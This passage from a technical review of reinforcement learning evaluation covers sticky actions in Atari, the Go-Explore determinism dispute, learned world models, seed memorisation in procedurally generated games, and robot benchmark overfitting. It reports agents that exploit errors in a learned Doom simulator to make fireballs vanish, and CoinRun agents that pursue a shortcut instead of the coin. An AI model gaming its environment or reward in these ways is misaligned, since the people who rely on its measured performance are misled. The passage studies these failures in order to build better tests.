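- Learning methods usually discount later rewards by a fixed factor per decision. If decisions vary in length, the discount per second of play becomes random as well.

The last option is to let the game run without waiting for the agent. Small variations in computing and communication time then change the frame on which each action arrives. Robots work this way, and so did the Minecraft and StarCraft platforms of the time. Nobody has to design the noise, and it resembles the conditions outside a simulator. But another laboratory with different hardware cannot reproduce the results, and on a sufficiently fast machine the delays may shrink until the game is deterministic again and an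 agent can succeed by memorising its moves.

Sticky actions avoid most of these problems, which is why Machado and colleagues recommended them for both training and testing. Their one large weakness, which the Pong agents exposed, is that everything in the game except the agent's own actions stays as predictable as before.

*STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) makes this objection more general. It argues that no-ops, human starts, sticky actions and random frame skips are too narrow, and that an agent can be robust to sticky actions without being robust to other kinds of randomness. Its benchmark changes the games themselves. In one Breakout example, the ball has a 0.15 probability of bouncing off a brick without breaking it, whatever the player does.

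The experiment used two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, which learn a model of the game and practise inside it. With random events of this kind, performance in Breakout dropped to 15% of the normal level. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only three training runs per setting and DreamerV3's normal Breakout score varied widely (61, with a standard deviation of 42).

Changing the games also has a drawback. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that Atari games are useful partly because professional designers made them for human players, without any learning algorithm in mind. Researchers who rewrite the rules bring back the bias that the original games avoided. Sticky actions add less variety but leave each game's design unchanged.

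### Current default settings

Sticky actions have been the ALE's default since version 0.5.0, but many people run the games through other software that turns them off. Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, offers each game in two main versions. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page recommends the newer one, v5, because it follows the 2017 guidelines, but describes the older one, which has no sticky actions, as the most popular.

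| Software | Stickiness | Frame skip |
|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium, ALE v5 games | 0.25 | 4 |
| Gymnasium, NoFrameskip-v4 games | 0 | 1 |
| ALE vector environment | 0 | 4 |
| OpenEnv's Atari environment | 0 | 4 |

The vector environment is the ALE's fast version for running many games in parallel. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, it begins each episode with up to 30 no-ops but leaves sticky actions off unless the user sets a probability. EnvPool is a similar program, and its *Atari* documentation also lists random no-ops among the standard preprocessing steps. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* gives a default sticky-action probability of zero for OpenEnv, a newer collection of environments for training agents.

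Two researchers who both report results "on the ALE" with default settings may have tested their agents under different rules. The Farama Foundation warns that a stickiness of 0.25 can lower scores and asks users to check the setting before comparing training curves.

Turning on sticky actions does not guarantee that episodes will vary. The emulator uses a PRNG to determine when to repeat an action, so a script that resets the PRNG to the same seed before every episode makes the game deterministic again.

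### Benchmarks that leave sticky actions off

Not all research in 2025 and 2026 uses sticky actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) tests its agents on 57 games with sticky actions and also follows other strict recommendations, such as giving the agent all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones. But Atari 100k, one of the most popular benchmarks of recent years, does not use sticky actions. It allows an agent only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games, so it favors methods that learn quickly.

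Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) state in *JEDI* that all of the benchmark's tasks are deterministic, so they had to test how their agent handled randomness separately, on three games with random frame skips between 2 and 6. The agent consistently did better than DreamerV3 on these games. Carmack, in the Keen Technologies notes, also regrets that Atari 100k results come from games without sticky actions.

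Atari 100k gives an agent only two hours of experience, much less than the 50 million frames the Brute had for its search in 2017, so wholesale memorisation is less of a worry. A more ordinary problem is that test scores can hide how fragile a policy is. If the game and the trained agent are both deterministic, 20 test episodes are the same episode repeated 20 times, so their average is the score of a single game and their standard deviation is zero.

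*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) evaluated agents on the Atari 100k games over 20 episodes each, with a different seed for every episode. For one agent, Simulus, episodes in every game but Pong began with a random number of no-ops, up to 30, to avoid repeated trajectories. This reduces repetition, but 20 draws from 31 possible starts contain only about 15 different ones on average, so some episodes may still be duplicates.

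*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, disables sticky actions to remove randomness. It tests vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 20 games. The models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and each played every game ten times, with ALE seeds 0 to 9. The game pauses while the model selects up to ten actions, each lasting three frames.

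There is a reasonable case for removing chance from the game. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can follow moving objects and act on what it sees, and differences between models are easier to detect without randomness. The models had not trained for these tests, so they had little opportunity to memorise a list of moves. They also played far from perfectly, and agents trained specifically for each game came first in 14 of the 16 games that had such agents.

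The seeds probably add little variety to the ten runs. Without sticky actions, a seed changes little in most Atari games, so the runs may differ mainly because the model's answers do. The set-up also allows a little memorisation. Each run lasts 30 seconds, and if the game ends early, a new one begins at once. The prompt includes the model's recent actions and the last three that earned or lost points (or cost a life), so a model could in principle repeat an opening that had just worked. This is unlikely to matter much for models that play this badly. It would matter more if developers began to train their models on the benchmark, because a model can memorise a fixed opening during training.

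### Latency and physical hardware

Some researchers think sticky actions help but leave the games too artificial. In the Keen Technologies notes, Carmack agrees that they are needed, and reports that an agent given only its own past actions can learn a deterministic game but becomes useless when the slightest noise is added. His main complaint is that researchers treat Atari like a board game. The emulator waits for the agent to decide and then carries out the move immediately, whereas a person needs more than 160 milliseconds to respond to something on a screen.

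At 60 frames a second, 160 milliseconds is nearly ten frames. Sticky actions with a repeat probability of 0.25 delay a new action by a third of a frame on average, or less than 6 milliseconds. A delay of ten frames or more happens about once in a million action changes. Sticky actions therefore make timing slightly uncertain but do almost nothing to simulate a slow reaction.

Carmack reports that older learning methods still perform fairly well when every action is delayed, although performance on Breakout drops quickly. Many newer methods fail because they learn to predict the game as if actions took effect immediately. Including the pending actions in the input would recover much of the lost performance, but he thinks this avoids the problem.

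*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports early results on how the time a network takes to choose an action affects its score. In Boxing, an ordinary PPO agent without delay scored 21.4, and a comparable agent with delay scored 2.8. In Breakout, the scores were 15.6 and 6.3. In Space Invaders, the delayed agent did slightly better, with 412 against 386. These results come from three runs of one million observations each, and the agents also differed in design, so the results show only that the effect of delay varies a lot between games.

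A constant delay does not stop an agent from memorising a list of moves. If every action takes effect exactly ten frames late, the agent can send each move ten frames early, and the game is as repeatable as before. The delay does test whether the agent can plan ahead of what it sees, but it has to vary to expose a memorised list.

Timing varies at least a little in physical equipment. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that moves a real joystick while a camera watches the game on a small screen. The game runs in the ALE at 60 frames a second and does not pause while the agent chooses an action. The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after an image appears on the screen, not counting the time the network takes to choose an action. Their agent learned on all six games they tried, in runs of five and a half hours.

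They then moved trained policies to a second robot of the same design. Performance fell in all six games, most in those that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In the two games where they let the agent continue learning on the new robot, its performance improved.

These agents were reacting to the screen, and unsteady motors and an unsynchronised camera would make it very hard to replay an exact sequence of inputs. But they had also adapted to the timing of one particular machine, which became clear only with a second robot. Sticky actions would not have revealed this, because the repeats follow the same probabilities in training and testing.

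## Searching a deterministic simulator, then playing in a random one

Researchers add random starts and sticky actions to stop agents from relying on determinism, but Go-Explore, a method from Uber AI Labs, uses it deliberately. It first searches a deterministic version of a game, where the same moves always produce the same result, for a sequence of moves that scores well. It then trains a neural network to play the same game with randomness added.

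In *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced the method with results on two Atari games on which almost every learning agent had failed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to collect keys and cross dangerous rooms while earning very few points, and ordinary methods usually fail to leave the first room. Pitfall has only 32 rewards in 255 rooms, and many actions lose a few points, so most agents learn to stand still.

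### How Go-Explore searches

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, which it calls cells. For each cell it stores the best known sequence of actions that leads there. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it found recently.
2. Go back to that cell.
3. Take random actions from there.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, the new route replaces the old one.

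The random actions need no neural network. In the 2021 version by Ecoffet and colleagues, each burst lasts 100 actions, and each action has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, so the character tends to keep moving in one direction.

The simplest way to define a cell is to shrink the screen. The 2018 version reduced it to a grid of 11 by 8 grey squares with eight levels of brightness, and treated screens that looked the same afterwards as one cell. The Brute and the Frogger search had no such rule. In other runs, the researchers defined cells by facts about the game, such as the room, the character's position and the number of keys, which they wrote code to read from the screen. This helped most in Pitfall, where different rooms can look identical.

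Returning to a known place before exploring helps because most learning agents explore by mixing random actions into their normal play. Suppose a room is 300 moves away and a wrong move at any point is fatal. An agent that acts at random 1% of the time reaches the room in only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its attempts. Go-Explore reaches it every time and only then starts exploring.

The search can return to a cell by loading a saved copy of the emulator's state or, if the game is deterministic, by replaying the stored actions. Loading is much faster, and on Montezuma's Revenge it let the search solve the first level 45 times faster than replaying did.

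### From a list of moves to a policy

The search produces a list of moves that fails if the game starts even slightly differently. The second phase, which the researchers call robustification, uses the list as a demonstration for a neural network that sees only the screen. They adapted the "backward algorithm", which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI had used on a human demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge. It places the agent near the end of the demonstration and trains it by reward until it scores about as well from there as the demonstration did. Then it moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats the training, until the agent starts from the beginning. The game includes random events throughout this phase, so the network has to learn to recover from them.

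The network can outscore its demonstration because it learns from reward rather than just copying. In one Pitfall run, a network trained from a 22,505-point demonstration scored up to 64,616. Ecoffet and colleagues put 11 games through both phases. The average score rose in seven, stayed the same in Freeway and fell in three. The largest fall was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588.

A fall in score could mean that the search had found a lucky route. In the coin-flip game with a fixed seed, for example, Go-Explore would quickly find the ten right guesses, but robustification with fresh flips would bring the average back to 5. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that some lucky sequences may be impossible to repeat reliably in a random environment, although they report that this wasn't a major problem in their experiments. Insufficient training could also explain the lower scores.

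### The dispute over sticky actions

The announcement of 26 November 2018 reported scores on Montezuma's Revenge far above the previous best average of 11,347. Lehman and colleagues had trained and tested their networks with up to 30 no-ops at the start of each game but without sticky actions. Two days later, The Register (2018) reported the objection that the method worked because the game was deterministic.

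On 3 December, the researchers replied that they had not known about the move to sticky actions, and agreed that it made the test much more random. They had already retested the same networks with sticky actions, and on 12 December they added results for networks trained with sticky actions. The table also includes the 2021 results.

| Training and test conditions | Montezuma's Revenge, image cells | Montezuma's Revenge, game-specific cells | Pitfall, game-specific cells |
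|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops in training and test (November 2018) | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| No-ops in training, sticky actions in test | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Sticky actions in robustification and test (December 2018) | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |
| Sticky actions in robustification and test (2021) | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

Sticky actions cut the original networks' scores by 45% to 85%, so 30 no-ops had been a weak test of how well they coped with randomness. Even so, they still beat the previous record on Montezuma's Revenge, and training with sticky actions recovered most of the loss in two of the three columns. The critics were therefore right about the test, but the method did not depend on an easy one. (The scores of 469,209 and 1,731,645 are not directly comparable, because the researchers extended the game's time limit in 2018 and kept the default limit in 2021.)

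With image cells, the 2018 version never found a reward in Pitfall. The 2021 version, which adjusts how it shrinks the screen image during the search, averaged 6,954 points with sticky actions, slightly above the human average of 6,463.

The other part of the objection was about training. Random Network Distillation, which held the earlier record, had to learn while the game was random, whereas Go-Explore searched in a game that repeated exactly. A higher final score therefore does not show that Go-Explore is better at learning under uncertainty.

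Lehman and colleagues replied that this does not matter if the goal is a policy that works and a simulator is available. Someone who wants a robot to find disaster survivors reliably does not care whether its training began in a deterministic simulator. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) made this a general principle: solve the simulated problem by any available means, including making it deterministic, and then make the solution robust.

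In a robot experiment in the 2021 paper, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It earned a reward only if the object ended up on the right shelf. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found many ways to do the task, and the resulting policies succeeded in 99% of trials. The experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it supports the argument about search but does not show that the policies would work on a physical robot.

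The researchers also acknowledged that some agents have to learn directly in the real world, where nobody can save a situation and reload it. They proposed separate benchmarks, one with randomness only in the test and one with randomness in training too. They said they had not tried Go-Explore on the second kind, where Random Network Distillation still held the record.

### Returning without a saved state

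Ecoffet and colleagues filled this gap in 2021 with a version that never reloads the game. It trains a policy that takes a target cell as an extra input and learns to go there. Distant targets are hard to reach directly, so the policy receives the cells along the best known route one at a time, as nearby goals. The policy also learns from recordings of its own rare successes.

This version trains with randomness from the beginning, so it needs no robustification phase. A route that worked only by luck is likely to fail when the agent tries to return by it. The policy also helps with exploration, because an agent that has learned to cross an obstacle does not have to rediscover how through random moves. Exploring with the policy found more than four times as many new cells as taking random actions.

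With game-specific cells, the policy-based version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. The best earlier result on Montezuma's Revenge under sticky actions was 11,618, so Go-Explore's success did not come only from determinism. But the version that reloads saved states scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall. These ratios are only a rough guide to how much the saved states helped, because the two versions differ in other ways and the policy-based version's scores were still rising when its training ended.

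### A game that exists only in a neural network

Go-Explore needs an existing simulator. Another approach is to train a neural network, called a world model, to imitate the environment and then use it as the simulator. An agent trained inside a world model can exploit the model's mistakes, which don't exist in the real environment.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tried this with a scenario from the shooting game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average score of 750.

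The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers and the agent's action. Together, the two networks formed a playable imitation of the game. The agent was a small controller with 1,088 parameters, which an evolutionary method tuned to survive inside the imitation.

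In early experiments, the agent found ways to move that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in certain ways. Neither trick works in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the second network had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches. They add that the controller received the network's internal state as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game's memory.

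*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, includes this case among those where agents broke the intended limits of their environment. The researchers wanted survival and rewarded it, so the reward was not at fault.

### What the temperature setting does

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imitation more random. Their network does not predict one future. It gives probabilities to several possible ones, such as a monster firing or holding still, and the simulator draws one of them at each step. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes those probabilities. If the network gives outcome i the probability pᵢ, the simulator uses

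pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the most likely outcome even more likely, and higher values make unlikely outcomes more common. If the network gives a monster a 10% chance of firing, that chance falls to 1.2% at τ = 0.5 and about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1, but rises to nearly 16% at τ = 1.3. Raising the temperature also widens the random variation within each outcome, so fireballs follow less predictable paths.

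The researchers trained an agent at each of five temperatures, then tested each one in the real game for 100 episodes. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
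| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived almost to the end of every episode in the learned game but did slightly worse than random play in Doom itself. The monsters in the learned game never fired at that temperature, whatever the agent did, so training gave no basis for choosing one policy over another. Choosing among the five agents by their scores in the learned game would have selected the one that did worst in Doom.

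Raising the temperature restored the fireballs and made the agent's tricks less reliable. A temperature of 1.15 gave the best result in the real game, Doom, where the agent scored higher than in the harder imitation. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, highlights this result.

At 1.30, the real score fell to 753, barely enough for the game to count as solved. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that too much randomness makes the learned game too hard for the agent to learn much from. The agent trained at 1.30 also played more cautiously, and its scores varied much less. The right amount of noise therefore depends on the game and on whether consistent scores matter more than a high average.

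Sticky actions would not have made the monsters fire at low temperatures.

### Learned simulators in 2026

Much of the recent work on this problem is about robots. Practice on a physical robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, so researchers train policies inside video models, which are networks that generate what the robot's camera would see. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that this is risky because the model's errors add up along whatever path the policy chooses. If the model stays fixed while the policy changes, it fails most often in situations that only the changed policy visits.

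*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of the problem. Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its average reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In the Doom example, π could be a policy that dodges fireballs and π′ one that makes them vanish. The paper proves that such pairs are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same score. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety. The proof shows that a bad pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can safely plan when small disagreements are acceptable.

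In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a physical robot arm that had to push a cube into a dustpan. After a first round of training in the video model, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, because the model did not accurately predict what would happen from there. The researchers recorded the new policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the model's training data and trained the policy again. The real robot succeeded at the cube task in 27% of trials before this training, 40% after the first round and 53% after the second. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the last gain is only four successes and could be chance. Success at a second task, placing a cup on a plate, rose from 13% to 37% and then 50%.

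The model's training data also included many attempts that narrowly failed. With these failures included, its videos showed the correct outcome in at least 90% of test cases, compared with 54% to 66% without them. A model trained mostly on successes tends to show success even when the robot would miss.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, also update the model with recordings of the improved policy, and they shorten the imagined episodes. Many of these begin just before a critical moment, such as a grasp that the policy often gets wrong, so the model has less time to drift from reality. They compared three ways to use 2,500 episodes from each of four sets of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark:

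| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.5% |
| Directly on the 2,500 episodes | 44.6% |
| In an earlier type of world model (WMPO) | 50.9% |
| In WoVR's world model | 69.5% |

On the set with the longest tasks, the earlier model did not improve the success rate, while WoVR raised it from 13.8% to 35.8%. The improvement carried over to physical robots. On a Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51% to 80%, and on a less precise arm it rose from 16% to 29%.

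Another approach is to trust the model less where it is likely to be wrong. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each imagined episode is, and gives the less reliable ones less weight in training. That network learned from errors its designers chose to measure, so it may miss other kinds. The world model's accuracy still matters a great deal. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), training in the least accurate model improved success on one set of tasks by 0.8%, compared with 33.4% in a model adapted to those tasks.

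Added randomness is therefore no longer the main remedy in this work. Jiang and colleagues add mild noise to some of the frames their model learns from, but they do so to help it cope with flaws in its own earlier output. The temperature setting worked for Doom because the model had left out a random event, and more randomness restored it. It would probably not help much with a model that mispredicts where a cube goes when a gripper touches it, but new data from the improved policy can correct that kind of error. Ha and Schmidhuber had already suggested collecting such data for more complicated tasks.

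### Where the score has to come from

Even a test in the real environment can overestimate an agent's performance if researchers also use it to choose the agent. The Doom score of 1,092 is the best of five results, so it is probably a little too high. To avoid this problem in Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues chose the best version of each network on one set of test episodes, then measured its score on 1,000 new ones.

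Liu and colleagues plot their policy's progress on the two physical tasks using its success inside the video model, but measure its final success rates in trials on the robot. Only these trials support a claim about the robot. A deterministic or learned simulator can likewise help find a solution, but the solution has to be scored under the conditions the claim is about. A policy must be tested in a random environment to show that it can handle randomness, and must also be trained in one to show that the method can learn despite randomness.

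## Memorising a fixed set of levels

Many environments build a new level for each episode, with walls, enemies and rewards in different places. A seed usually determines the level, so if training uses only 200 seeds, the agent plays the same 200 levels repeatedly and can memorise each one. Choosing among them at random for each episode doesn't prevent this.

One list of moves is no longer enough, because the agent has to work out which level it is in. It can often identify the level from the first screen, or otherwise from the first random events. Suppose the coin-flip game uses eight seeds, and each seed's sequence begins with a different combination of three flips. An agent that sees each flip after guessing it has to guess the first three blindly, but then it knows the seed and gets the other seven right from memory. It averages 8.5 out of 10, however good the random number generator is.

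This agent has a closed-loop policy, so fixes that stop the Brute may fail to stop it.

### How many seeds are enough in theory

Ng and Jordan's PEGASUS method scores every policy on the same batch of random sequences. Their theory gives a batch size at which memorising those sequences can't distort the scores much.

Start with a single policy, chosen before anyone looks at the seeds, and suppose that the total reward of an episode (the return) always lies between 0 and 1. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the average return over m random seeds differs from the true average by more than ε with a probability of at most

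2e^(−2mε²).

Training chooses among many policies, however, and it favours those that did well on these particular seeds, perhaps by luck. Let Π be the set of policies it can choose from and |Π| their number. The probability that at least one of the estimates is off by more than ε is at most |Π| times the figure above. It is therefore no more than δ if

m ≥ ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²).

For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies that make one yes-or-no choice in each of 1,000 recognisable situations. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 697, and dividing by 0.02 gives roughly 35,000 seeds. With that many seeds, there is at least a 95% chance that all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ scores are within 0.1 of their true values.

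| Policies to choose from | Sufficient number of seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 185 |
| 65,536 | 739 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 35,000 |
| All settings of a network with a million 32-bit parameters | about 1.1 billion |

These figures are a worst-case guarantee, so they have to hold even if training finds the luckiest policy in the whole set. Real training often needs far fewer seeds. For example, Ng and Jordan taught a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal one kilometre away using only 30 random sequences. The policy was simple and calculated two actions from fifteen features of the bicycle's state. They trained ten such policies and tested each on 50 rides, and no ride was longer than about 1.07 km. Policies from an earlier method had taken winding routes of about 7 km.

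Ng and Jordan's own guarantee uses a more general measure of complexity that also covers infinite sets of policies. With finitely many actions, the required number of seeds depends on the complexity of the policies, not the size of the environment.

With infinitely many actions, even very simple policies can exploit any finite set of training seeds. Ng and Jordan construct a game in which the agent takes one action and then wins or loses a point with equal probability, so every policy averages zero. The program decides the result by drawing a number between 0 and 1, and each action loses on a different half of that range. For any finite set of draws, some action's losing half contains none of them, so that action wins on every training seed and appears to be worth a full point. The problem would disappear if every action lost on the same half, even though the odds would be identical. The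 way a simulator uses its random numbers can therefore matter as much as how many seeds it has.

### Mazes learned by heart

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) generated small mazes from seeds to see how much real networks memorise. Each maze contains two objects that add a point each, two that subtract a point each, and a key that adds 0.1 and ends the episode. A perfect score is 2.1. An agent that hasn't taken the key after 200 steps loses a point.

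They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on levels from other seeds. In a second experiment, the seed also determined at random whether each object in a training level earned or cost a point. The object's appearance then revealed nothing about its value, and an agent could do well only by memorising the levels. The test levels kept the normal rewards. These are the scores in the simplest mazes, which are empty rooms, averaged over the three agents that did best in training:

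| Training levels | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the training score was perfect in every row, even though one agent was useless on new levels and another was excellent. The random rewards show how much the networks could memorise. The networks learned 1,000 arbitrary levels almost perfectly and still remembered a good deal about 10,000.

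The network's design also affected scores on new levels. The agents in the table used convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, so an object triggers the same detectors wherever it appears. After training on 1,000 levels, networks without this feature scored 1.6 on new levels, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional networks.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the usual remedies during training, starting the agent at a random spot in the maze, using sticky actions, or doing both. The agents' policies were already random, since the agent drew each action from probabilities given by the network. Test scores improved somewhat, but the agents could still learn mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. Using both remedies together made it noticeably harder to memorise many levels, but only in the mazes with scattered obstacles.

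The same remedies also did not reliably detect memorising. When Zhang and colleagues retested normally trained agents on their training levels with random starts or sticky actions, agents that failed on new levels still scored well.

One agent had trained on only ten mazes with long tunnels. Sticky actions sometimes pushed it off its route, but it corrected itself and finished with almost the full score, seemingly because it had remembered what to do at each position near its usual path. When it started somewhere else in the same maze, it got stuck in a corner until time ran out. A random start could therefore reveal that an agent knew only one route. Another agent had trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, which taught it to find its way around any of them. It coped with random starts too, although it had only memorised which objects to collect.

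Their main version of sticky actions was milder than the standard rule. It repeated the action the agent had requested one frame earlier, so no action could arrive more than one frame late. They also tested the standard rule at several strengths. It lowered the scores of agents trained on 10 levels and on 10,000 levels by about the same amount, so it didn't reveal which agents had memorised their levels either. They recommend testing on separate levels, even in environments that already contain randomness.

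### CoinRun and Procgen

The mazes were small, and 1,000 levels were nearly enough in the easiest ones. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) found that a more complicated game, CoinRun, needed many more levels. CoinRun is a platform game in the style of Sonic. The character starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right.

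Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, on anything from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small network and by agents with a deeper one based on the IMPALA design.

| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: test | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
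| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved a third fewer new levels than familiar ones. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network had almost closed the gap, but the small one still had a gap of nearly 12 points. The number of levels needed to prevent memorising in CoinRun therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

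The number of levels needed to close the gap between training and test scores also varies between games. In random mazes where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, the gap was still almost 12 points at 16,000 levels and closed only at about 128,000. A harder version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, had no real gap at 25,600 levels, where agents scored 12.2 in both training and testing. With unlimited levels, they scored about 16 in both, so extra levels can improve an agent even after they have stopped it from memorising.

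Added randomness helped more in CoinRun than in Zhang's mazes, where it helped a little but left plenty of memorising. When the researchers trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one, test scores rose more than with any standard method against overfitting, such as hiding random parts of the picture. The two results are compatible, and the researchers expected the benefit of randomness to vary a lot between environments.

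*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that build their levels from seeds, to find out whether CoinRun was typical. Agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games the training scores also rose once the set was large enough, probably because skills learned on easy levels helped with harder ones.

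One of their experiments imitates the way agents train on Atari. The agent always played the same levels in the same order, advancing when it completed a level, and any failure ended the episode. In most games, agents learned to complete the first several levels, which looked like real progress, but they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about how to play. They think sticky actions address this problem only superficially, because the agent still meets nearly identical situations over and over.

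### Patterns that every level shares

Training on many levels doesn't help if they all share the same shortcut. CoinRun always places the coin at the right-hand end, so an agent can earn the reward by running right and ignoring the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin after training, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

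In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels and then played levels with the coin in a random place. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Most of the coins it collected were in its way, and when a coin wasn't, the agent carried on to the right. It had learned something true of all 100,000 training levels rather than memorising them individually.

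Changing the generator slightly to vary the coin's position worked much better than adding more levels of the same kind. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to go for the coin if it could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and they then found coins in the rest of the level too.

The order of events can also be a shortcut. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, includes an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune on how neural networks learn without forgetting. Evolving networks had to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers randomised the food and poison objects in every generation so that the networks couldn't inherit the answer.

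Some networks did very well even though they had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating the next object after poison and refusing it after food, whatever the object looked like. The researchers had randomised which objects were food and which were poison, but not the order in which they appeared. Once they randomised the order too, this strategy stopped working.

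### Robot arms that reach for the old position

A more recent case involves vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Researchers commonly compare them on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark also used in the WoVR experiments. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see.

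Researchers changed the tasks in several ways and found that models with standard scores above 90% could fall to 0%. When they changed the positions of objects in one group of tasks, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. The robot arms often reached for the place where the object used to be. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of meaningless letters.

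LIBERO-PRO has two position tests. *RageVLA* (2026) explains that the leaderboard counts only the one where objects swap starting areas. The other gradually moves one object to one side and covers only ten of the 40 tasks. In that test, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero soon after the shift exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 lasted until about 0.4.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models with different changes and found the same weakness, but usually a smaller drop when objects moved. Their test shifts the target without breaking its described relation to other objects, so a bowl next to a box stays next to the box. Four of the models illustrate the range (success rates in per cent):

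| Model | Standard test | Changed object layout | Changed starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
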